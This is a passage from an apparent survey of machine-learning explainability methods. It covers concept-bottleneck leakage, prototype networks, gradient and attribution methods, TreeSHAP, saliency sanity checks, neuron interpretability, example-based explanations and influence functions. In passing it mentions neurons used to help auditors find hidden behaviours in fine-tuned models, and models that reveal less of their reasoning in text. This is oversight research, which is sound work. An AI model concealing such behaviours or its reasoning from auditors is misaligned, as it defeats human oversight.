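In one version of the robot experiments, the list of concepts was incomplete because the annotators had seen only six of the ten foot shapes, and 40% of the test robots had one of the other four. Even with every listed concept corrected, the bottleneck model reached only 85.7%, because corrections can't add a missing concept. Three designs that were more elaborate and let extra image information through also failed to beat the standard network in this version.

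On another task the bottleneck was a large advantage. Skirzyński and colleagues had models check completed Sudoku boards and pass doubtful ones to a person, while staying 99% accurate on the boards they decided. A bottleneck model with one concept for each row, column and block decided 79.8% of the boards without help, compared with 2.6% for the standard network. The task suits the design unusually well, because a board is valid when all 27 concepts are true.

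### Concepts that carry hidden information

Rudin's faithfulness argument assumes that a built-in explanation is accurate. In a concept bottleneck model it may not be, because the number labelled "savings" can also carry other information. For example, if gamblers repay less often and the bank statements show gambling, joint training rewards the network for underestimating gamblers' savings by 2, which lowers their scores by 6 points. The savings estimates still look good on average. But when the clerk corrects one, the correction also removes the gambling information, and the prediction may get worse.

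Researchers call this *leakage*. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Such a model can score well on both labels and concepts, so ordinary testing won't reveal the problem.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage can occur without joint training. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. The only two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", which were false for every image and so couldn't help tell odd from even. They trained the concept network first, without reference to that task, and then trained a second network to do the task from the first network's output probabilities. Without leakage, accuracy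 should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The predicted probability that an image is a 4 depends on how far the image lies from the network's boundary for 4s, so it retains information about the digit's shape.

Mahinpei and colleagues also tried adding spare, unlabelled nodes for missing concepts and training the network to make its concepts uncorrelated, but neither kept leaked information out of the named concepts. Rounding each concept to yes or no removes the decimals, which carry much of that information. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, say that models with yes-or-no concepts have no leakage by definition if developers also train the two stages independently. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a good deal about the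 images.

Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Parisini and colleagues count leakage as information beyond what the true concept labels contain. They distinguish extra information about the final label from extra information about other concepts, and measure both with mutual information, a statistic for how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Concept-task leakage is present when

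$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

where $\hat{C}_i$ is the learned concept, $C_i$ is the true one and $Y$ is the label. Scores based on these quantities predicted well how models would respond to corrections.

Skirzyński and colleagues found that leakage can make a model less accurate when its concepts are corrected. In a bottleneck model whose robot concepts had been chosen by a language model, correcting every concept to its true value reduced accuracy from 72.7% to 64.1%. Accuracy fell by a similar amount when they only rounded the model's own concept answers to yes or no, which changes none of the answers. This showed that the second stage had been relying on the decimals. Accuracy also fell after corrections on two real datasets. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports no sign of leakage in a model that represents the dependencies between concepts, while a model trained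 without human concept labels leaked strongly.

Not everyone wants to eliminate it. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. With only 22 bird concepts, a leak-free model reached 47.6%. A model with 500 additional unlabelled values reached 73.3%. It also responded well to corrections, because training included an extra loss:

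$$\mathcal{L}_{int} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[L_Y\bigl(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\bigr)\bigr]$$

The extra loss is the label error after someone has set every concept to its true value, so the model has to learn to use corrected concepts. When training included this loss, 4.3 of the five highest-weighted inputs for a typical species matched those in the leak-free model, compared with 2.0 without it. Two runs of the leak-free model shared 4.5 with each other.

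This is good evidence that leakage need not spoil corrections, but it doesn't show what the 500 values contain. That may not matter much for identifying birds, but in a lending model the values could encode an applicant's neighbourhood. In a medical example from Parisini and colleagues, a model recommends cancer treatment from biopsy concepts but also contains a hidden encoding of whether the cancer has spread. A doctor can't check a recommendation if the main reason for it is missing from the listed concepts.

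### Prototypes that match for the wrong reasons

A prototype network shows which two patches are similar, but people have to guess how they are similar. In *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) give the example of two objects that are both red and round. A person may assume the model matched them by colour when it used their shape.

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) trained ProtoPNets on CUB, then altered correctly classified photos with noise too faint for people to see. A prototype of a bird's head that had matched the head in the clean photo now matched the stomach with an even higher score, though the network still predicted the correct species.

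Noise of that kind has to be created deliberately, so their second experiment is more worrying. They compressed the training photos of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEGs, a change that people barely notice and that could easily happen when photos come from different sources. When they tested uncompressed photos of those species, the similarity scores dropped sharply. The networks had been using traces of the compression to recognise species, while the explanation appeared to show only a match between two bird parts. Training on noisy or altered images made the matches more robust but lowered accuracy.

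*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) proposes a different repair, which adds information about which visual properties, such as hue, shape or texture, matter for each prototype. This helps with red and round objects, but it gives a self-explaining model a post hoc explanation. Some prototypes are also poor. *Diverse by Design* (2026) shows a ProtoPNet with five background patches among its prototypes for the American goldfinch. A redesign that makes prototypes cover different parts and trains the model to favour the bird over the background reached 81.7% on CUB.

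Newer prototype models have a more basic problem because they use vision transformers, in which the numbers for one patch absorb information from every other patch. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) tested how much this matters by having the network process each highlighted region alone. On CUB, a transformer version of ProtoPNet lost 40 percentage points of accuracy, and a later model, ProtoViT, lost 82 and fell almost to chance. Some of that drop could come from unfamiliar input, since the networks had not been trained on isolated regions, but retraining them on such regions recovered only part of the loss. When the researchers painted over a part with the photo's average colour, existing models still gave the part 75–95% of its original credit.

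The paper's own model processes each part of the input separately and lets parts interact only in pairs, with a visible term for each pair in the final sum. Painting over a part reduces its credit to 3% of the original value. Across 11 datasets, the model was more accurate on average than the interpretable models that leak, although its main version uses a larger network than some competitors.

### Readable structure in language models

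Language models make it possible to write the bottleneck in ordinary words. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), the system describes an image in a caption, and a text classifier predicts the category from the caption. Adding one concept typical of the correct category raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points on the 20 categories with the most errors. This shows that the classifier uses the caption, but the test favors the system because whoever adds the concept has to know the right answer. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that some software now uses the same design to make decisions, with a language model answering a fixed set of questions and a written rule turning the answers into an action.

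Chung-En Sun and colleagues (2025) build concepts into the language model itself in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*. They add a layer of named concepts that users can inspect and adjust to steer the text. A short list of concepts can't contain everything needed to write a sentence, so the model also has an unlabelled channel. Adversarial training discourages that channel from carrying information about the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga defends much the same compromise for images.

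Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on computer code without specifying any concepts. They forced most of the weights to be zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. For simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they could then isolate the small circuit responsible and follow its calculation. These circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with similar prediction loss. More zeros made the models easier to understand but less capable. Larger models improved that trade-off, but the researchers had not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

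## Explanations that use a model's internals (model-specific)

Few developers train networks with sparse weights or named concepts, but anyone with an ordinary network's weights can compute explanations that someone who sees only inputs and outputs cannot. The biggest gain is usually speed. The software that trains neural networks already calculates how the output depends on every number used to produce it, so one backward pass through a trained network can score every pixel of a photo. Access to the internals can also replace an estimate with an exact answer, as with decision trees, and it lets researchers study the steps between input and output.

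With model-specific methods, a lender that replaces its neural network with a random forest has to change its explanation method too, and can't easily compare the new method's scores with the old one's. Rejected applicants, journalists and customers who reach a model through a web service can't use these methods unless the company shares the weights or runs the method for them.

### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

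The *gradient* lists how fast the output $S$ changes as each feature of the input $x$ changes:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

A network is a chain of simple steps, so software can find the gradient by multiplying the steps' rates of change, working from the output back to the input. This is called *backpropagation*. A heatmap of the scores over a photo is called a *saliency map*.

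The loan model's gradient is 2 for income, 3 for savings and −1 for debt, the same as LIME's coefficients. A common variant, gradient × input, multiplies each of these by the applicant's figure, giving 80, 15 and −15, which add up to the score of 80.

Gradients mislead when a model's output levels off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

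$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

This function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, so gradient × input is also 0, even though $x$ is the only feature and the output is 1. For the same reason, if a lender's model gave no higher score for savings above some amount, gradient × input would attribute none of the score to savings for an applicant above that amount.

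Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient over the whole straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. The contributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$ if the function is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Programs approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, which is usually accurate to within 5%. Developers can check the total against the actual change in output.

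The loan model's gradient is the same everywhere, so starting from the average applicant, Integrated Gradients gives (40 − 50) × 2 = −20 for income, (5 − 10) × 3 = −15 for savings and (15 − 10) × −1 = −5 for debt, the same values as SHAP.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP can disagree when features interact. Suppose the output is the smaller of two features, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). The first feature is the smaller one all along the straight line from baseline to input, so Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit. SHAP switches one feature at a time from its baseline value to its input value and averages over the possible orders. The output rises only when the second switch is made, whichever feature that is, so each feature gets 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike.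 This doesn't rule out SHAP, which averages over many paths, and they concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective. SHAP is also much slower on images, since even one ordering of the pixels in a 100 by 100 photo takes 10,000 runs of the network.

### Choosing a baseline

The Integrated Gradients result of 1 in the levelling-off example depends on using 0 as the baseline. A baseline of 0.5 gives 0.5, and a baseline of 1 gives 0 because the function is flat from 1 to 2. The plain gradient needs no baseline, but it describes only small changes around the input.

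As with SHAP, the loan attributions depend on the baseline. If the baseline is an applicant with no income, savings or debt, the rejected applicant's income contributes +80 instead of −20. The average applicant is the better baseline for explaining a rejection because that applicant would have been approved.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline for photos, because it scores near zero and contains no signal of its own. A near-zero score isn't enough by itself. An imperceptibly altered photo of a microscope can score zero for "elephant", but if it is the baseline, the attributions for an elephant photo may pick up artefacts from the microscope. But with a black baseline, $x_i - x_i'$ is zero for every black pixel, so a crow's black feathers get no credit however much the network relies on them. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use a vector of zeros, which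 corresponds to no actual word but works because training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

Sarpong and Commey list other baselines, including the average input, random training cases and a blurred copy of the photo. Some researchers use a counterfactual as the baseline.

### Grad-CAM and relevance propagation

Pixel-level gradients often look like static. Grad-CAM, which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2016, produces a smoother map by working at the last convolutional layer of an image network. That layer produces a stack of grids $A^k$, and each grid records where in the photo some pattern appears. Grad-CAM gives each grid a weight, which is the average gradient of the class score $S_c$ over its $Z$ cells, and then adds up the weighted grids:

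$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Bigr)$$

Suppose a fur grid has a weight of 2 for the class "husky" and a snow grid has a weight of −1. A cell with a fur value of 3 and a snow value of 1 gets 6 − 1 = 5. A cell with no fur and a snow value of 4 gets −4, which the formula raises to 0. Each grid may be only 7 by 7 cells, so Grad-CAM can show which part of the photo mattered but not fine detail.

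Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from 2015, starts with the output and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each neuron's share again until it reaches the input. If neuron $j$ has activation $a_j$ and connects to neuron $k$ with weight $w_{jk}$, its share is

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\, R_k$$

The loan model has only one step, so LRP divides the score of 80 into 80, 15 and −15, the same as gradient × input. The two methods also agree for deeper networks whose layers add no constants and whose only nonlinear steps are ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero. Developers therefore usually modify the LRP rule. One version adds a small number to the denominator to keep it from getting too close to zero, and another gives extra weight to positive contributions.

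LRP and DeepLIFT can give different explanations for two networks that always produce the same output. Sundararajan and colleagues compare these two:

- $\max\bigl(0,\ \max(0, x_1) - 1 - \max(0, x_2)\bigr)$
- $\max\bigl(0,\ \max(0, x_1 - 1) - \max(0, x_2)\bigr)$

Both networks return 1 for the input (3, 1). With a baseline of zeros, DeepLIFT gives contributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" counts this against LRP and DeepLIFT, because retraining could change the explanation without changing any prediction. That is a serious problem for an applicant who wants to know why a lender rejected them. It matters less to an engineer studying how one particular network computes its output.

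### TreeSHAP

Gradients are useless for explaining decision trees, because a tree's output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold and then jumps. The lender's yes-or-no decision has the same problem. The gradient is zero between the average applicant and the rejected one, except at the jump, so Integrated Gradients gives 0 for every feature even though the decision changes.

TreeSHAP avoids this by using the structure of the tree. A feature's Shapley value for the whole tree is the sum of its Shapley values for the individual leaves, so the program can handle one leaf at a time. Suppose that $d$ different features are tested on the path to a leaf with output $c$. Only these features affect whether a case reaches that leaf, so the program can ignore the rest.

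For each of the $d$ features, let $o_i$ be 1 if the applicant's value passes the test and 0 if it doesn't. Let $z_i$ be the share of training cases at that split that pass, which stands in for the feature when it is absent. With a set $S$ of features present, the leaf contributes

$$c \prod_{i \in S} o_i \prod_{i \notin S} z_i$$

There are still $2^d$ possible sets. But the Shapley formula gives the same weight to all sets of the same size, so the program needs only one total for each size. It can get these totals by multiplying out the brackets $(z_j + o_j t)$ for the other $d-1$ features, where $t$ is a placeholder that counts the features present. If $e_s$ is the coefficient of $t^s$, then

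$$\phi_i = c\,(o_i - z_i)\sum_{s=0}^{d-1}\frac{s!\,(d-s-1)!}{d!}\, e_s$$

The saving is like that in expanding $(1+t)^{20}$, which stands for more than a million combinations but has only 21 coefficients.

Suppose a tree approves applicants with an income of at least 45 and savings of at least 8. Half of past applicants passed the income test, and 80% of those also passed the savings test. An applicant with an income of 50 and savings of 5 passes the income test but fails the savings test. For income, the other bracket is $0.8 + 0t$, so its contribution is (1 − 0.5) × ½ × 0.8 = 0.2. For savings, the other bracket is $0.5 + 1t$, so its contribution is (0 − 0.8) × ½ × (0.5 + 1) = −0.6. The two contributions add up to −0.4, the difference between this applicant's result of 0 and the average of 0.4. The tree doesn't use debt, so debt's contribution needs no computation.

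For $T$ trees with up to $L$ leaves and depth $D$, TreeSHAP's running time grows in proportion to $TLD^2$. Evaluating every subset of $M$ features separately would take time proportional to $TL2^M$. A forest of 100 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of 6 needs on the order of 230,000 steps, whether the data has 20 features or 2,000. The result has no sampling error. But another version of TreeSHAP fills in absent features from a chosen set of reference cases instead of using the shares at each split, and it can return different values for the same tree.

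### Testing saliency maps against random networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. First they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. Then they trained networks on shuffled labels to more than 95% training accuracy and compared the resulting maps with those of networks trained on the real labels.

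As more of the network was made random, maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as it passes back through each ReLU, kept producing almost the same map. Its maps looked like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training. In maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had become random, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost immediately.

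Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) confirmed in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* that the bird stays visible because both methods multiply by the input. They also found that the conclusions about images don't carry over directly to text. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the task. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed the checks when the networks classified pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label.

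Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two problems with using the test to rank methods. First, the test rewards noise, because two unrelated patterns of static have almost no similarity. A method that produced only static would get an excellent score. Second, randomizing the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomization.

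In tests that blurred patches of a photo and measured how the prediction changed, Guided Backpropagation and LRP did much better than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. This only partly defends Guided Backpropagation, since a map that just outlines the main object might also do well. It is still a bad sign if a map never changes when the model's weights do, but we can infer little about a map's quality from a large change. Newer work such as *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses this weight-change test as one diagnostic among several.

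No correct saliency map is known for photos, so Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, tested saliency methods on datasets built from logical rules, where they knew which inputs the classification required. Every method they analysed missed some of the required information in at least one scenario.

### Attention weights

Many networks that process text have attention layers. An attention layer gives each word an *attention weight*, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the words' vectors. These weights look like a ready-made explanation of the output, but Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that words also affect the output by other routes, such as a recurrent network's memory.

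In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found that attention weights often correlated poorly with gradient-based scores, and that very different weights could give nearly the same prediction. The prediction can stay nearly the same because earlier layers mix information between words. If two words' vectors have become almost identical, swapping their weights from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9 barely changes the weighted average.

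Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied later that year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights separately for each input, without showing that any model would learn them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to use different weights, then passed those weights to a simpler classifier, which performed worse than with the original weights. The original weights therefore contained useful information about the task, but this doesn't mean they fully explain a prediction.

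Researchers studying language models have since treated attention as one step in a longer calculation. Attention weights show which words a layer reads from, but not what information it takes from them. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) trains separate replacement modules for these two parts of attention in GPT-2, so that the explanation includes both.

### Circuits, features and neurons

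A *circuit* is a group of internal components that work together to produce some behaviour. To trace one, researchers have to decide what counts as a component. Neurons are the obvious choice, but many seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons.

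Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, therefore used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that converts the neurons' activations $a$ into a longer list $h$, consisting mostly of zeros, and then converts it back into an approximation $\hat{a}$. Its training minimises a loss of roughly this form:

$$\lVert a - \hat{a}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i |h_i|$$

The second term keeps most entries at zero. Researchers call the entries "features", although they are patterns inside the model, not its inputs. A *transcoder* is similar but approximates what a layer does to its input, so researchers can replace the layers with transcoders and trace how one feature activates another.

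The explanation then describes a substitute for the network and, like a post hoc surrogate, may not be faithful to the network itself. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's computation could be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoder features. They traced circuits directly between neurons, using gradients to score each neuron's contribution.

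In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, retrained the image model InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture. The new version had the same size and training data, but 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. In the language model Qwen3-32B, preliminary audits suggested that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function and another 7% or so have two related functions.

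The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. During training, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" also came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata regards this as one job with offshoots, but someone who saw only the finished neuron could reasonably count two jobs.

Predicting a neuron's behaviour is a better test because it doesn't require anyone to count the neuron's functions. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and gave them to another model. Using only a description, that model distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, and they also say that some neurons do have unrelated functions.

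Much of the older evidence concerned what makes a neuron activate. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output. The paper describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that activates for both a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron could still add unrelated concepts on different occasions, so this claim is narrower than Cammarata's.

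They also revisited two other objections to studying neurons: that a neuron's meaning shifts between layers, and that networks spread each fact over many neurons. They found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong did usually require changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about such interpretations. Adding the same vector to a model's activations at four different strengths steered it towards four different tasks, so a vector's meaning within the network may depend on its size.

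Even if most neurons are readable, an explanation may need too many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep prediction loss from rising more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The study didn't test the claim that 90% of neurons have one main job. But nobody can read 286,000 neuron descriptions to understand one token, so researchers still need a way to pick out the few neurons that matter for a particular question.

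A small selection of neurons is already enough for some practical purposes. Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its earlier goal of decomposing whole networks and towards uses like these. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their text reveals less about how they reached an answer.

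## Explanations that show cases from the data (example-based)

Example-based methods explain a prediction, a model or a dataset by showing cases, usually real ones from the training data. A rejected loan applicant would get little from a list of neurons, but most people can learn something from another person's case.

People use the common formats to answer different questions. The table shows each format applied to the applicant with an income of 40, savings of 5 and a debt of 15, written (40, 5, 15), who scored 80 and needed 120.

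| Format | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar case | Who else did the model treat this way? | (41, 6, 15), denied with 85 |
| Nearest case with the other outcome | Who nearby got a different decision? | (48, 14, 15), approved with 123 |
| Semi-factual | What could change without changing the decision? | (55, 5, 15), denied with 110 |
| Prototype | What does a typical denied applicant look like? | (36, 7, 12), denied with 81 |
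| Criticism | Which cases do the typical ones fail to represent? | (10, 60, 0), approved with 200 |
| Influential example | Which training cases most affected this prediction? | an old loan whose removal would noticeably change the weights |

The approved neighbour is a counterfactual explanation taken from a real person's case. The neighbour has a higher income and more savings than the applicant, so the applicant can't tell whether they would need both. The data may not contain a closer match, so most counterfactual methods construct a case instead.

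### Similar cases

A program can find similar cases by measuring the distance from the applicant to every training case and returning the closest few. The result depends on how it measures distance. Straight-line distance weights all three figures equally, so (40, 5, 25) and (40, 15, 15) are equally close to the applicant, even though the first has 10 more in debt and scores 70, while the second has 10 more in savings and scores 110.

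The main objection to example-based explanation is that a case may be similar for reasons the model doesn't use. Even a well-chosen case can mislead. The applicant's most obvious similarity to (41, 6, 15) is a debt of exactly 15, so they may conclude that debt was the problem, although it accounted for only 5 of the 40 points between them and the average applicant. Prototype networks have the same problem.

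One response is to base the similarity measure on the model. Poché and colleagues describe several ways to do this for neural networks, such as comparing two cases' activations in the last hidden layer, or their feature attributions instead of their features. If we compare contributions to the loan score, (40, 5, 25) is 10 away from the applicant and (40, 15, 15) is 30 away.

Random forests offer a natural measure of similarity, because cases that the forest treats alike tend to end up in the same leaves. The simplest version is the share of trees in which two cases fall in the same leaf. *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* (Yampolsky, Desai and colleagues, 2024) uses a refined version that also accounts for which cases each tree was trained on. Its similarities match the forest closely enough to recover the forest's predictions.

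Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, compared a network's label for each of 1,000 test images with the label of the nearest training image. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos, the labels matched 33% of the time when distance was measured in the network's first layer and 88% of the time in its last. They then removed a test image's nearest neighbours from the training data, retrained the network, and repeated this for 500 images. About a fifth of the predictions changed, but removing 20 neighbours changed no more of them than removing one, and the average loss went down. Retraining is partly random, which could account for many of these changes. Last-layer neighbours are therefore good evidence of how a network groups images but weak evidence of what caused a prediction.

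Using a model-based distance also only partly resolves the objection, because people still have to guess which shared feature mattered. The lender could show each feature's contribution alongside the cases, with 80, 15 and −15 for the applicant and 82, 18 and −15 for the similar case. But for a neural network, those numbers would come from an attribution method, which may not be faithful to the model either.

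### Semi-factuals

A semi-factual tells the applicant that they would have been denied even with an income of 55. For an input $x$ and a model $h$, Poché and colleagues define it as the most distant case with the same prediction:

$$\text{SF}(x) = \arg\max_{x'\,:\,h(x') = h(x)} \text{dist}(x, x')$$

Taken literally, this definition picks unhelpful cases. The lender would also deny someone much further from the applicant, with no income, no savings and a debt of 200, but the applicant would learn nothing from that case. Poché and colleagues therefore add that a semi-factual should lie in the direction of the nearest decision boundary, which here separates approvals from denials. An income of 55 is in a useful direction, because the applicant would reach the boundary at 60 if their savings and debt stayed the same. KLEOR, an older method, looks for a real case between the applicant and their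 nearest neighbour with the other outcome.

According to psychological research that Poché and colleagues cite, "if only" statements make people see a stronger causal link and assign more blame, while "even if" statements reduce both. "You would have been approved with an income of 60" and "you would have been denied even with 55" are both true, but the second may make an applicant less likely to blame the lender.

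### Prototypes and criticisms

An auditor can't read a million loan files, but could read ten well-chosen ones. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) presents MMD-critic, a method for choosing such cases. It first picks prototypes that together resemble the whole dataset, then picks criticisms, which are the cases that the prototypes represent worst.

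To compare the prototypes with the data, it uses a statistic called *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). For a dataset $X$ of $n$ cases $x_i$ and a set $Z$ of $m$ prototypes $z_j$,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar{k}(Z, Z) - 2\,\bar{k}(Z, X) + \bar{k}(X, X)$$

The function $k$ measures how similar two cases are, and $\bar{k}(A, B)$ is its average over every pair with one case from $A$ and one from $B$. A common choice is $k(x,x') = \exp(-\gamma\lVert x-x'\rVert^2)$, which is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for distant ones, with $\gamma$ setting how fast it falls. The first term raises MMD² when the prototypes resemble each other, the second lowers it when they resemble the data, and the third is the same whichever prototypes the program picks. The program starts with no prototypes and repeatedly adds the case that gives the lowest MMD² until it has $m$ prototypes.

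Suppose four past applicants had savings of 4, 5, 6 and 20, and $\gamma$ is such that similarity is 1/2 at a difference of 1 and 1/16 at a difference of 2. With one prototype, MMD² is 0.38 for savings of 5, 0.60 for 4 or 6, and 0.88 for 20, so the program picks 5. To find criticisms, it uses the *witness function*:

$$\text{witness}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x, x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} k(x, z_j)$$

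This is positive where the prototypes underrepresent the data and negative where they overrepresent it. It is 0.25 for savings of 20 and −0.11 for savings of 4 and 6. The applicant with savings of 20 has the largest absolute value among the cases that aren't prototypes, and so becomes the criticism. If the user had asked for two prototypes, the program would have picked this applicant as the second. So the number of prototypes the user asks for can affect whether a case counts as typical or badly represented.

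Adding one prototype at a time may miss the best combination. Gao (2017), in slides also titled *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, presents a proof that this search reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value of its objective. The proof requires different cases to have almost no similarity to each other. With 1,000 cases, the similarity between any two can be at most about a billionth of a case's similarity to itself. This guarantee will therefore rarely apply to real data, though the search may still work well.

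*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) applies MMD-critic to CIFAR-10. Many of the criticisms are planes on a white background, which suggests that most planes in the dataset are in the sky. A developer might suspect that a classifier relies on blue backgrounds. But MMD-critic doesn't use the classifier, so the developer would have to run the classifier on those photos, or measure similarity in one of its layers, to learn anything about the model.

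Kim and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which, according to *SAMOSA* (2025), participants were most accurate at a classification task when they saw both prototypes and criticisms. This is some evidence that the examples help people understand a dataset, but understanding a model trained on it is a different task.

### Influence functions

A similar or typical case may have had little effect on training. To learn which old loans led the model to weight savings so heavily, the lender could remove one loan at a time, retrain the model, and see what changed. This is *leave-one-out retraining*, and for a million loans it would take a million training runs. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They come from 1970s statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang popularised them in machine learning in 2017.

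Training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ (the model's weights) that minimise the average loss $\ell$ over $n$ examples. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\hat\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \Bigl[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i, \theta) + \epsilon\,\ell(z, \theta)\Bigr]$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero. For it to stay zero as $\epsilon$ changes, the parameters have to move at the rate

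$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z, \hat\theta)$$

$H$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and its inverse makes the parameters move further in the flatter directions. Each example starts with a weight of $1/n$, so removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon$ to $-1/n$. Multiplying the resulting shift by the gradient of the loss on a test case gives the estimated change in that loss:

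$$\ell(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta_{-z}) - \ell(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z, \hat\theta)$$

Here $\hat\theta_{-z}$ denotes the parameters after retraining without $z$. If the result is positive, removing $z$ would increase the loss on the test case, so $z$ was helping.

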